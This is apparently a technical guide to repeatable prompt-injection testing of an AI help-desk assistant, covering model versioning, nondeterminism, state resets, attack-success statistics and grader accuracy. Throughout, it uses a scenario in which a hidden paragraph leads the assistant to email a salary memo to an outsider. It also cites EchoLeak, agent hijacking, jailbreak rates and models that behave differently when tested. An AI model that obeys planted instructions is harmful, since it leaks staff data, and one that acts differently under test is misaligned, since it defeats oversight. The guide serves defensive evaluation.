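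- On the same day, new code exposed a compiler fault that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. It happened only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Pinning the model would not have prevented any of these. If the help-desk team had tested Sonnet 4 during that worst hour, roughly 16 of 100 single-request runs would have gone to the wrong servers. An agent that makes several requests per run could have fared worse, because the routing was "sticky" and tended to send follow-up requests to the same faulty server. Misrouting also varied by cloud platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

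Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If the company that runs the model can miss such a fault for weeks, a customer with 100 runs is unlikely to spot it from the success rate alone.

OpenAI has made similar corrections without changing a model's name. On 25 September 2026 it fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An attack hidden in a screenshot could easily have become more effective that day, because the models could read it better.

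Providers eventually announced those changes, but *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports one that users had no obvious way to notice. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same political questions through its chat interface every day for about a month. They also asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The model usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026.

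On those six days its comments averaged 82.5 in length against 71.0, and its average score for proposed reforms was 3.41 against 3.67. Only about 4 in 10,000 ways of picking six days from the 29 would produce a gap in the reform scores that large. Its scores for presidential actions barely changed. The researchers suspect that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. They also caution that a model's statement about its own cutoff does not reliably identify it. The evidence comes from a chat product, and Anthropic's promise about API identifiers may not apply there.

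*LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that the behaviour of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 changed dramatically between mid-August and early October, even through the API.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. At that setting, the software is supposed to take the most probable next word every time, which removes the deliberate randomness, but the probabilities themselves can vary slightly from one request to the next.

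The cause is the way computers add. They store most decimal numbers approximately and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change the total. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example, in which 10²⁰ is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line the 0.1 disappears, because it is too small to affect the stored value of such a large number.

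A language model adds up very long lists of numbers to produce each word, and the software splits those lists into parts that it can process at the same time. For years, the usual explanation for varying outputs was that some parts finished sooner than others, so the order of addition was random. The forum post summarises a 2025 post of the same title by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which argued that this is rarely what happens. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes the 2025 post's main conclusion that outputs vary because the load on the server varies, and with it the batch size.

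A provider saves time by processing several customers' requests in one batch. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the batch size influences how the software splits its sums. If the help-desk question shares a batch with three other requests on Monday and 40 on Thursday, the software may add the same numbers in a different order. The results differ by a tiny amount, which usually has no effect. But if two candidate words are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

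Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). It then replaced the parts of the software that add numbers with "batch-invariant" versions, which add in the same order regardless of batch size. After this change, all 1,000 outputs matched.

The remedy makes the model slower, because the software can no longer split each sum in the fastest way. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the slowdown at about 34% but does not say who measured it or on what hardware. The code is public, and LMSYS has built a deterministic mode into SGLang, free software for running language models. Only teams that run their own model can use this mode, and customers of a hosted model have no control over which other requests share their batch.

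Software bugs can also make temperature zero fail. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable word at that setting. The company worked around the fault, then removed the workaround in August 2025, which exposed the compiler problem.

Even if a temperature of zero made runs fully repeatable, it would be the wrong setting for testing an assistant that runs at 0.7 in production. Runs at zero would follow nearly the same path, so the tester might record a 0% success rate for an attack that works on one employee in five.

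Some providers accept a seed, a number that starts the random draws from the same point each time. A change in batch size can still alter the probabilities, and therefore the output, even with the same seed. Some providers also return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the system behind a response. If the fingerprint changes during a test, the team knows the service changed and can separate the runs from before and after. An unchanged fingerprint is weaker evidence that the service stayed the same, because the provider decides which changes alter the fingerprint. The harness should record the seed and fingerprint when available.

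### Checking which model a provider serves

An outside tester can check for changes without access to the provider's systems. The simplest method would be to repeat some questions and compare the answers, but answers vary even when the model is the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and fix the settings.
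2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from a reference, such as a copy of the model that the tester runs or the same service at an earlier date.
3. Collect ten answers to each prompt from the service as it is now.
4. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and count how often they have the same character in the same place.
5. Combine these similarities into a distance:

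   distance = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

6. Mix all the answers to each prompt, divide them at random into two groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.
7. Conclude that the model has changed if the real distance is larger than, say, 95% of the random ones.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.42 within the reference sample, 0.40 within the new sample and 0.35 between them. The distance is 0.42 + 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.12. If both samples came from the same model, answers would be about as similar between the samples as within them, and the distance would be close to zero. The random divisions show how far from zero it can get by chance.

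Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. In the typical case, it detected the alteration about 77% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which changes a model's output very little. It detected every swap to a completely different model, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three times in four.

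They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed from the published model as much as another company's model would have. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the output. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and its services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider knew about the work before publication.

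A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not whether the service is less accurate or easier to attack. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the tester has no published weights to compare against and can only compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. The help-desk team could save 250 answers on the day of its first test and collect 250 more before each later test. At a 5% threshold, a weekly check would raise two or three false alarms a year.

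The choice of prompts limits what the test can find. Ordinary prompts could miss a new safety classifier that acts only on attacks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, using harmful requests as well as maths and science questions. It also used LLMmap, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers. The two methods gave broadly consistent results, and both indicated that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were not behaving like the official models. According to the paper, however, a pass does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled outputs.

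A security team usually cares more about whether the model has become easier to misuse than about whether any wording has changed. Kaplan's method tests for this directly by putting a fixed set of safety questions to the model before and after a change, having another model judge the answers, and comparing the scores. Before that, it compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. This "null test" shows how much apparent change is noise.

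With a modest number of questions, Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. The change affected only some kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it. Kaplan deliberately caused the changes by training two small open models, so nobody yet knows how well the method detects a provider's routine updates. The method would fail with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

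### When a pinned model is retired

A pinned hosted model lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. In November 2026, the retirement schedule published by OpenAI included these snapshots:

| Model | Date of notice | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-2025-08-07) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| o3 (o3-2025-04-16) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o (two snapshots) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
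| GPT-4.1 (gpt-4.1-2025-04-14) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 (gpt-5.1-2025-11-13) | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |

GPT-5 was available for about 16 months, so a team that tested it at release could have repeated the test one year later but not two. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, and at least three months for specialised variants. Notice for preview models may be as short as two weeks. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

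Aliases also cause confusion when models are retired. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that a list of retirements included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot it pointed to, so customers could not tell whether the snapshot would also be retired.

After the shutdown nobody can repeat the runs exactly, as Zhang and colleagues found when they could not check PoisonedRAG's results on PaLM 2. Some customers may be able to keep access by renting dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team, but most will have to prepare before the shutdown. The help-desk team should run its full set of attacks on the old and new models in the same week, with the same documents and settings, so that it can connect its old results to the new ones. It should also keep the complete transcripts.

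The team should keep its prompts and test cases in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and evaluation dashboard for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so a test kept only there could be lost while the model it was written for is still available.

### Hosted models and open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. A team that downloads them can keep the files indefinitely and confirm with a hash that they have not changed. If the team also fixes the serving software and hardware and uses batch-invariant code, it can realistically expect to repeat a run exactly. Another team can try the same attack on the same model years later.

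A model's behavior in a test depends on how it is served as well as on its weights. The services that Gao and colleagues examined were all supposed to run Meta's published weights, but a third of them behaved differently from those weights. Providers often quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and serving software can differ in how it samples words. The team should therefore save the number format, the serving software's version and the template that combines the system prompt, documents and question into one input.

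Open weights do not help much if production uses a hosted model. The help-desk team could get perfectly repeatable results from Llama, but could not use them to learn how often GPT-6 Astra sends the salary memo to an outsider. An open model is still useful as a control. If the team runs the same attacks on both models each time and the open model's attack success rate suddenly shifts, something in the harness or documents has probably changed.

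### Matching production and switching safeguards off

OWASP advises testing a live system's exposure with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production. Testers should also send attacks through the system's own API rather than straight to the model, so that the usual filters can act on them. A model tested without its filters may follow an injection that they would have removed, and a filter that works well when tested alone may miss text that the ingestion software has altered.

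Testers have good reasons to turn safeguards off for other measurements. AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters in its July 2026 evaluation of what the models could do. A government that wants to know whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack learns little from a refusal, because an attacker may get around it or steal the weights.

A company can also remove one safeguard at a time to find out how much it depends on each. Suppose the help-desk assistant sends the memo in 6 of 100 runs with its output filter on, which is how employees use it, and in 30 of 100 with the filter off. The filter is stopping most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and a fault in it could raise the success rate about fivefold. Readers would think the assistant was much more exposed than it is if the team published the 30% without the setting, and they would not know how much it depended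 on the filter if the team published only the 6%.

OWASP recommends testing the checks on tool calls without the model. The tester forges a request to email the memo to an outside address and sends it directly to the software that controls the mail tool. If the software accepts the request, the only barrier was the model's adherence to its system prompt, which OWASP does not count as an enforced control against injection. This test gives the same result every time because no model is involved.

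The team may not be able to switch off the provider's safeguards. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor alongside some agent tasks that checks for signs of misaligned behaviour and can stop a conversation for review. Because the monitor runs separately from the agent, it might stop one run before the email and another just after it. The harness should record these runs as stopped by the provider. If it counted them as failed attacks, a change to OpenAI's monitor would look like an improvement in the defences being tested.

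## Repeating a test and comparing the results

With the documents, model and settings fixed, the help-desk team can run the same attack 100 times and count how often it works. The count is only useful if every run starts from the same state, but an assistant that sends email and stores notes changes that state as it works. The team also needs to do enough runs to tell a real change from chance, and to score every test the same way.

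### Restoring the starting state

Suppose that in run 12 the assistant obeys the planted guide, emails the memo and saves a note that payroll documents should go to an outside address. If its memory carries over, that note will be in its input when run 13 starts, and the success rate could rise over later runs even though the attack hasn't changed.

Agents that operate computers routinely change files, accounts, settings and caches, so *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, makes the reset part of the test environment's specification. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement system for agents, does the same and warns that without an explicit reset, results can depend on the order of the tasks. The help-desk team has to restore all of these:

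| Part | What a run can leave behind | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Downloads, drafts, temporary files | Delete the container and start a new one from the same image |
| Documents and index | An edited or added page | Load the corpus snapshot |
| Agent memory | Notes written on the attacker's instructions | Load the same invented histories |
| Mail accounts | Sent messages, replies, unread mail | Empty the mock mailboxes and load the starting messages |
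| User accounts and keys | Open sessions, changed permissions | Recreate the test accounts and issue new keys |
| Background work | A queued email or scheduled job | Cancel it and confirm that it has stopped |
| Clock | A later date | Set the same date and time |

Teams can easily overlook the clock as a source of differences between runs. If the software inserts today's date into the prompt, or the search favours recent pages, a run in June differs from one in March. The team can prevent this by starting every run at the same simulated time. The harness should keep the real time, because its encrypted connection to the model's provider can fail if the clock is wrong.

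A reset can fail without an error message, so the harness should hash the restored files and databases, compare the results with the saved hashes, and start the run only if they match.

In *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five recent models attempted coding tasks from two existing benchmarks, once from a clean start and once from files or a machine that an earlier agent had left behind. The request and the hidden scoring tests were the same both times. With the leftovers, success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on one benchmark, where the ranking of the models also reversed, and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on the other. The models tended to accept the earlier work instead of checking it against the request.

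The experiment used ordinary coding tasks rather than attacks, and it kept only leftovers from attempts that the earlier agent had wrongly declared finished. Randomly chosen leftovers would probably do less damage. Still, the experiment shows that a different starting state can affect results more than the difference between two models.

### When a run is over

A run can still have effects after the assistant stops. Suppose the mock mail server takes 30 seconds to process its queue, and the assistant sends the memo at the end of run 12. The harness checks the outbox while it is still empty and records a failed attack. When the message arrives during run 13, the harness records a successful attack for that run, even though the assistant may have resisted the attack in run 13.

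*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) distinguishes the two problems in this example. The harness scored run 12 before its result was final, and run 13 was not separate from run 12. Waiting for the queue to empty makes run 12's result final, but the message stays in the outbox unless the harness also clears the outbox.

The researchers demonstrated both problems with recorded tool calls and a small local service that applied changes after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. Immediate scoring missed the change in all 150 trials that had a delay. When two runs shared the service, the first altered the second in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the harness waited for the change, restored the starting value and checked it. The researchers chose the delays, so these figures do not indicate how often the problems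 occur in real tests.

They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Eight clearly described how they reset or deliberately kept their state, but none gave a complete rule for unfinished work. Six did not mention unfinished work, and for the other four, the rule was partial or the question did not apply. One person classified the benchmarks, which may have safeguards that their documentation leaves out.

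Casheekar and Tangirala propose listing every operation that might outlast a run, with its job number, its status when the run ended and what happened to it afterwards. The help-desk team could keep such a list for emails and memory updates, and give each run its own outbox so that a late message cannot appear in another run's results.

Some tests need state to carry over from one conversation to the next. To find out whether a planted memory note affects the answer to a payslip question a week later, the team has to leave the note in place. It should then count the two conversations as one run and reset the state after the second.

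### A manifest for the help-desk test

The manifest is the record of every version, setting and snapshot needed to rebuild the test. This one is invented, with shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test and dates | HD-031, 9–10 March, all times in UTC |
| Model identifier | claude-sonnet-4-6, called through the provider's own API |
| Configuration hash | 7be2…c91a (system prompt, sampling, tools, permissions, filters, retrieval) |
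| Corpus snapshot | helpdesk-corpus-14, hash 03fd…88e1 |
| Container digest | a65c…1f07 |
| Starting state | state-06: memory, mailboxes, accounts, simulated time 09:00 on 2 March |
| Network policy | closed-v3; boundary check passed before all 400 runs |
| Attack set | vpn-guide-v5: 20 wordings of the hidden paragraph |
| Grader version | leak-check-v8: canary search, then a pinned model for paraphrases |
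| Number of runs | 400 completed (20 per wording), 3 stopped by the provider, 2 harness crashes |
| Transcripts | Archive HD-031, hash e4d0…52bb |

A container digest is a hash of the image from which the harness builds each container. Somebody can move an image's name, which often ends in "latest", to a newer image, just as a provider can redirect a model alias. A hash shows that something has changed but not what, so the team also has to save the configuration file. The saved copy should leave out keys and passwords, since many people will read the manifest.

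The harness should fill in the manifest from what it loaded. If a tester copies the manifest from the test plan, any mistake in the plan will be repeated. In Anthropic's July 2026 incidents, the plan was for a closed network but the real network was open, so a manifest copied from the plan would have been wrong. The sample therefore includes the result of the boundary check as well as the policy's name.

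Each run also needs its own entry, with a run number, the manifest's identifier, the attack wording, the start and end times, and the score. Testing software can record much of this automatically. AISI describes detailed logs and traces as a standard part of Inspect in the announcement of its Engineering Playbook, a guide to building evaluation systems.

### Finding the runs that a fault affected

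In June the team discovers that container a65c…1f07 had a faulty mock mail server, which silently dropped any message over a certain size. Some attacks that looked like failures may have succeeded. The team searches its manifests for the container's digest and finds three tests that used it, including HD-031. Without manifests, the team would have to guess which tests were affected from dates and people's memories.

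If the transcripts contain the email tool calls, the team can rescore the runs from them. If the logs recorded only what reached the outbox, the team has to repeat the runs. If it can do neither, it should withdraw the result and tell anyone who relied on it.

A company that buys its tests from a specialist depends on the specialist's records. The SC Media commentary on testing contracts recommends two clauses. One requires the tester to report a serious defect in any setup used for the customer's runs, even if the defect was found during another customer's test. The other gives the customer the right to have its past runs checked against the faulty configuration. The commentary warns that logs may have expired by the time of that check, and that the team that ran the test may not be the one that maintains the harness. The contract should also set how long the tester keeps its records.

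A fault in one test can also cast doubt on tests with a similar design. After its July incident, AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation and began to audit earlier evaluations for behaviour it might have missed.

### What the success rate estimates

The attack success rate divides successful attacks by total attempts, as in *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents. The team has to decide before the test what counts as an attempt, because if it decided afterwards it could easily drop the runs it didn't like without meaning to. In HD-031 it excludes the two harness crashes, because the assistant never had a chance to finish, and separately reports the three runs that the provider stopped.

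The measured success rate is an estimate of p, the fixed but unknown probability that one attempt succeeds. If 72 of 400 runs succeed, the rate is 18%, but another 400 runs might give 16% or 21%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a team should define p before measuring it, by stating what counts as success, which attacks or goals p covers and what conditions apply. For the help desk, p could be the probability that the assistant puts text from the memo in a message to an outside address when an ordinary employee asks one VPN question. This definition would cover hidden paragraphs of the kind in the attack set and the configuration in the manifest.

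### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For an attack that works 4% of the time, the chance grows like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 74 | 95% |

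If an attack succeeds in 4% of runs, a team that tries it ten times will miss the weakness about 66% of the time, since 0.96^10 ≈ 0.66. The team needs 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, because solving 0.96^k = 0.05 gives k = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.96 ≈ 73.4.

Even 100 runs without a successful attack do not show that the assistant is safe. An attack with a 3% success rate would fail in all 100 runs about one time in 20. If employees ask the VPN question 1,000 times a year while the planted guide is in the collection, a 3% rate means about 30 stolen memos. OWASP advises testers not to dismiss an outcome with a serious impact just because they rarely observe it.

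The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose half of the possible wordings of the hidden paragraph work 8% of the time and the other half never work. The average is still 4%. If the tester picks one wording at random and runs it 74 times, the chance of seeing a success is only about 50%, because half of the wordings cannot work. If the tester picks a new wording at random for each run, the chance is 95% again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats choosing a random request for each attempt and repeating a single request as separate cases.

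The agent-hijacking experiment that CAISI published in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, shows the same effect in real results. The average success rate for a single attempt was 57%. If every attack had had that chance on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, but only 80% did. Some attacks must therefore have had a very low chance of success, while others worked easily.

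The five injection tasks also varied in how much harm they would do, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task's success rate as well as the average. Stealing data had a low success rate, but its consequences were serious enough to need attention.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* later analysed a much larger public test, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. The formula does not describe such a contest well, because p rises as people learn from their failures and improve the attack. Repeating a fixed attack 25 times is closer to what an automated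 attacker does by sending the same email again and again.

The opposite count treats an attack as successful only if all k attempts work, which measures how dependable the attack is. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this count for jailbreaks, and the resulting rate falls as k increases. The two counts can differ widely for the same runs. In *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary banking work, one Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts but none of them all eight times. An attacker who needs only one copy of the memo has to succeed only once, so the help-desk team should report the success rate for a single attempt and the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts.

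### When two success rates are comparable

Many published comparisons mix these ways of counting. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for GCG, an established method that adds a computed string of characters to the request. For its own jailbreak, the study generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and counted a success if that response worked. For GCG, it generated one response per request. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success about 98% of the time.

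They then tried the simplest alternative, repeating the plain harmful request. With 50 responses per request at a very high temperature, Llama 2 7B gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model. Different graders produced the two figures, so the gap is uncertain, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness could have come from the number of tries.

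Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and the test measures those probabilities accurately. Matching the number of attempts helps meet the first requirement. The second can fail because of the attack set or the grader. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. A high success rate on such questions is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. The help-desk equivalent would be an attack that makes the assistant email the public VPN guide to an outsider.

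If the team saves the outcome of every attempt, a later reader can calculate either the single-attempt rate or the at-least-once rate from the same data. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

### Retesting after a fix

Suppose the attack works in 18 of 100 runs. The team adds a filter, and the attack then works in 9 of 100. The rate has halved, but the team needs to know how much of that could be luck. For independent runs, the usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates is:

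margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. With these results:

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.09 × 0.91/100) ≈ 0.094

The difference is 9 points, plus or minus about 9.4, so the true change could be anything from a slight increase to a fall of 18 points. The retest is inconclusive and does not show that the filter failed. If the team gets the same rates from four times as many runs, 400 each, the margin halves to about 4.7 points, and the team can reasonably conclude that the success rate fell by between 4 and 14 points.

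Before the test, the team can calculate how many runs it needs. If a filter really cuts the rate from 18% to 9%, a comparison with 100 runs each has slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference. About 225 runs each would raise that chance to 80%. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does this calculation. The team should also fix the number of runs in advance, because if it keeps adding runs until the difference looks convincing, it will sometimes mistake chance variation for a real effect.

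Testing many things at once creates false alarms in a similar way. If the team tests 20 attack wordings separately and the filter has no effect on any of them, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change at the 5% level. One remedy, Holm's method, ranks the 20 results from the smallest p-value to the largest. The first p-value has to be at or below 5% ÷ 20, the next at or below 5% ÷ 19, and so on until one fails. The team has to include every comparison it made, not just the interesting ones.

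Before blaming or crediting the filter, the team can repeat the old test with nothing changed. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) did this with prompt injections against a system that chooses from a fixed list of actions. It ran 510 cases three times with identical requests, making five calls per case. In 506 cases, the system chose the attacker's action equally often in every run. An assistant that takes many steps would probably vary more, and the team needs to know by how much.

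### Runs that share an attack wording

The margin of 4.7 points assumes 400 independent runs. In HD-031, though, the team ran 20 wordings of the hidden paragraph 20 times each. Runs with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 runs of one wording provide less information about hidden paragraphs in general than single runs of 20 different ones. Suppose these are the results before and after the filter:

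| Wordings | Successes per wording before (of 20) | Successes per wording after (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 that look like IT policy | 9 | 5 |
| 4 that look like a system message | 5 | 2 |
| 4 that claim to be urgent | 3 | 1 |
| 4 that ask politely | 1 | 1 |
| 4 in another language | 0 | 0 |

The totals are 72 of 400 before and 36 of 400 after, or 18% and 9% again. To allow for the shared wordings, the team calculates a success rate for each wording and treats the 20 rates as its data. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is the standard deviation of those rates divided by √20. If the team had used 20 unrelated wordings before and after the filter, with the same spread of results, the margin for the difference would be about 8 percentage points, not 4.7.

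But the team used the same wordings both times, so it can pair the results. It subtracts the second rate from the first for each wording, which gives drops of 20, 15, 10, 0 and 0 points in the five groups, and calculates the standard error from the 20 drops. The margin is now about 4 points. Pairing helps because some wordings work much better than others, and that variation cancels out when the team compares each wording with itself.

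*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and unpaired comparisons, with and without shared questions, and recommends reporting the paired differences. According to a 2026 study by Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

The team needs the wider margin only if it wants to know whether the filter works against wordings other than these 20. An attacker can write new ones, so the team usually gains more from adding wordings to the test than from repeating the ones it has.

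Pairing works best if everything except the filter is the same. The team should rerun the unfiltered version too, alternating it with the filtered one, so that a change in the provider's service affects both. It should also rerun ordinary VPN questions, because a filter that blocks all outgoing email would stop the attack but make the assistant useless.

### Checking the grader

A change of grader can look just like a fix. Suppose the true success rate is 9% and stays there. The grader is a model that recognises 90% of real leaks but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless runs. On average, it will report:

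0.90 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.91 ≈ 17%

Before the retest, the provider updates the grading model, which now wrongly flags only 1% of harmless runs. The reported rate falls to about 9%, although the assistant is as vulnerable as before. The team should therefore pin the grader's model, prompt and threshold, and list them in the manifest. When it wants a better grader, it can rescore the old transcripts with the new version, so that the results it compares come from the same grader.

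Repeating a test makes it more likely that a grader's false alarm will be counted as a successful attack. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers has about an 87% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent a model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no attack added, and counted a request as a success if any of its 100 answers was judged harmful. One grader, which looked for phrases typical of a refusal, gave a success rate of 100%. Two others gave 80% and 50%, and manual inspection gave about 42%.

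*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels on jailbreak responses. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the graders' results were close to guessing. Combining several graders did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

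Those figures probably overstate how poorly graders perform on ordinary test results. People labelled only responses that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any grader would get right. The study also cannot show how many harmful responses that other grader missed.

Graders can be much more accurate when they have evidence of what an agent did. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-using agents, people checked 100 runs without seeing the grader's decisions. They agreed with the grader on 96, and the other four were false alarms by the grader. Whether an agent carried out an action is clearer than whether a text is harmful, and the help-desk test mostly requires the first kind of judgment. Its canary search decides most runs without a model, so the grader only has to judge paraphrased leaks.

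The team still has to check the grader on its own transcripts, separately for the versions with and without the filter, because a fix can change how the assistant writes and therefore how often the grader makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that graders often mistook one older model's unusual way of declining for a harmful answer. With the filter, the assistant might start saying that it will not forward "the salary figures for Tom Adeyemi", and a grader could wrongly count the name as a leak.

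With a few hundred runs, people can do much of this check themselves. Suppose the grader flags 40 of 400 runs. The team reads all 40 and confirms 36 leaks. It then reads 60 of the other 360, chosen at random, and finds one leak the grader missed, which suggests about six among the 360. Adding these to the 36 gives a best estimate of 42 leaks, or 10.5% of runs, though the six are uncertain because they rest on a single case. The team can keep the 100 transcripts it has read, with their correct labels, and test any new grader on them before using it.

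## Where a controlled environment misleads

A test can give the same result every time and still be wrong about production. The help-desk team's invented documents, closed network and frozen search index each make the test environment a little less like the system that employees use. Fidelity is how closely the two match in the respects that affect the result. The main objection to controlled testing is that it gives up fidelity for safety and repeatability, so a low attack success rate may hold only in the test environment. How much this matters depends on what that environment leaves out.

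### Weaknesses that exist only in production

A team can reproduce only the parts of production it knows about in a test environment. Suppose an AI assistant's production account still belongs to an old group called "HR migration", which can read every payroll folder. Nobody remembers the group, so the team doesn't recreate it in the test environment, where the assistant can open only a few invented files. The test would miss most of what an attacker could steal.

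A test environment can mislead when it leaves out connections between services. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot worked because a separate Microsoft service fetched the link that Copilot had written. A test environment with only Copilot and a mailbox would have shown Copilot writing the link, but no data leaving the system.

Mock tools hide some weaknesses too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing customer-service agents in simulation before they serve customers. The test agent used the same tool descriptions as in production, but any tool that could change something returned an invented reply in the right format. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read tool calls. The tests could not show how the real back-end systems would respond, how long those systems would take or what lasting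 changes they would make. The developers therefore used simulation to screen new versions and combined it with live evaluation.

The help-desk team can close part of this gap without copying any data. It can export production's group memberships, mail rules and list of connected services, then compare them automatically with the test environment's. The comparison would reveal the "HR migration" group, but not a connection missing from the company's own records or how two services behave together.

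### Why EU law requires tests on live systems

For the most important financial systems, the EU requires security tests on live production systems rather than a copy. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial companies to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers who might plausibly target the company. According to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, the regulator tells companies if they have to do this.

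The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out detailed rules for threat-led tests. According to the regulation, conventional penetration tests often examine one system in isolation, and so miss how an attack could move through a company's people, processes and technology. The active part of a threat-led test should last at least 12 weeks so that testers have time to complete every stage.

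The Commission acknowledges that a live test could crash critical systems, or lose, change or disclose data. It attaches these safeguards, among others:

- A small control team inside the company assesses the risks beforehand and reviews the possible effects throughout the test. The risks include corrupted data, harm to third parties and systems that the testers fail to restore fully.
- The responsible authority takes part in every phase.
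- Outside testers normally need insurance, at least five references and a manager with at least five years' experience of such work.
- Testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions, make uncontrolled changes or attack systems outside the agreed scope.
- The testers use kill switches that limit the attack by scope and date. Afterwards they remove any malware and securely delete the passwords and keys they obtained.

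The argument for live testing applies well to AI agents. A prompt injection can pass through a shared document, the model, the mail server and a technician who approves messages, and a test copy may reproduce any of these inaccurately. A bank's assistant could be subject to these tests if it supports a critical function. DORA, as published on EUR-Lex, also says the bank's contracts for such functions must require technology suppliers to cooperate with the tests. Those suppliers could include the company that hosts the model.

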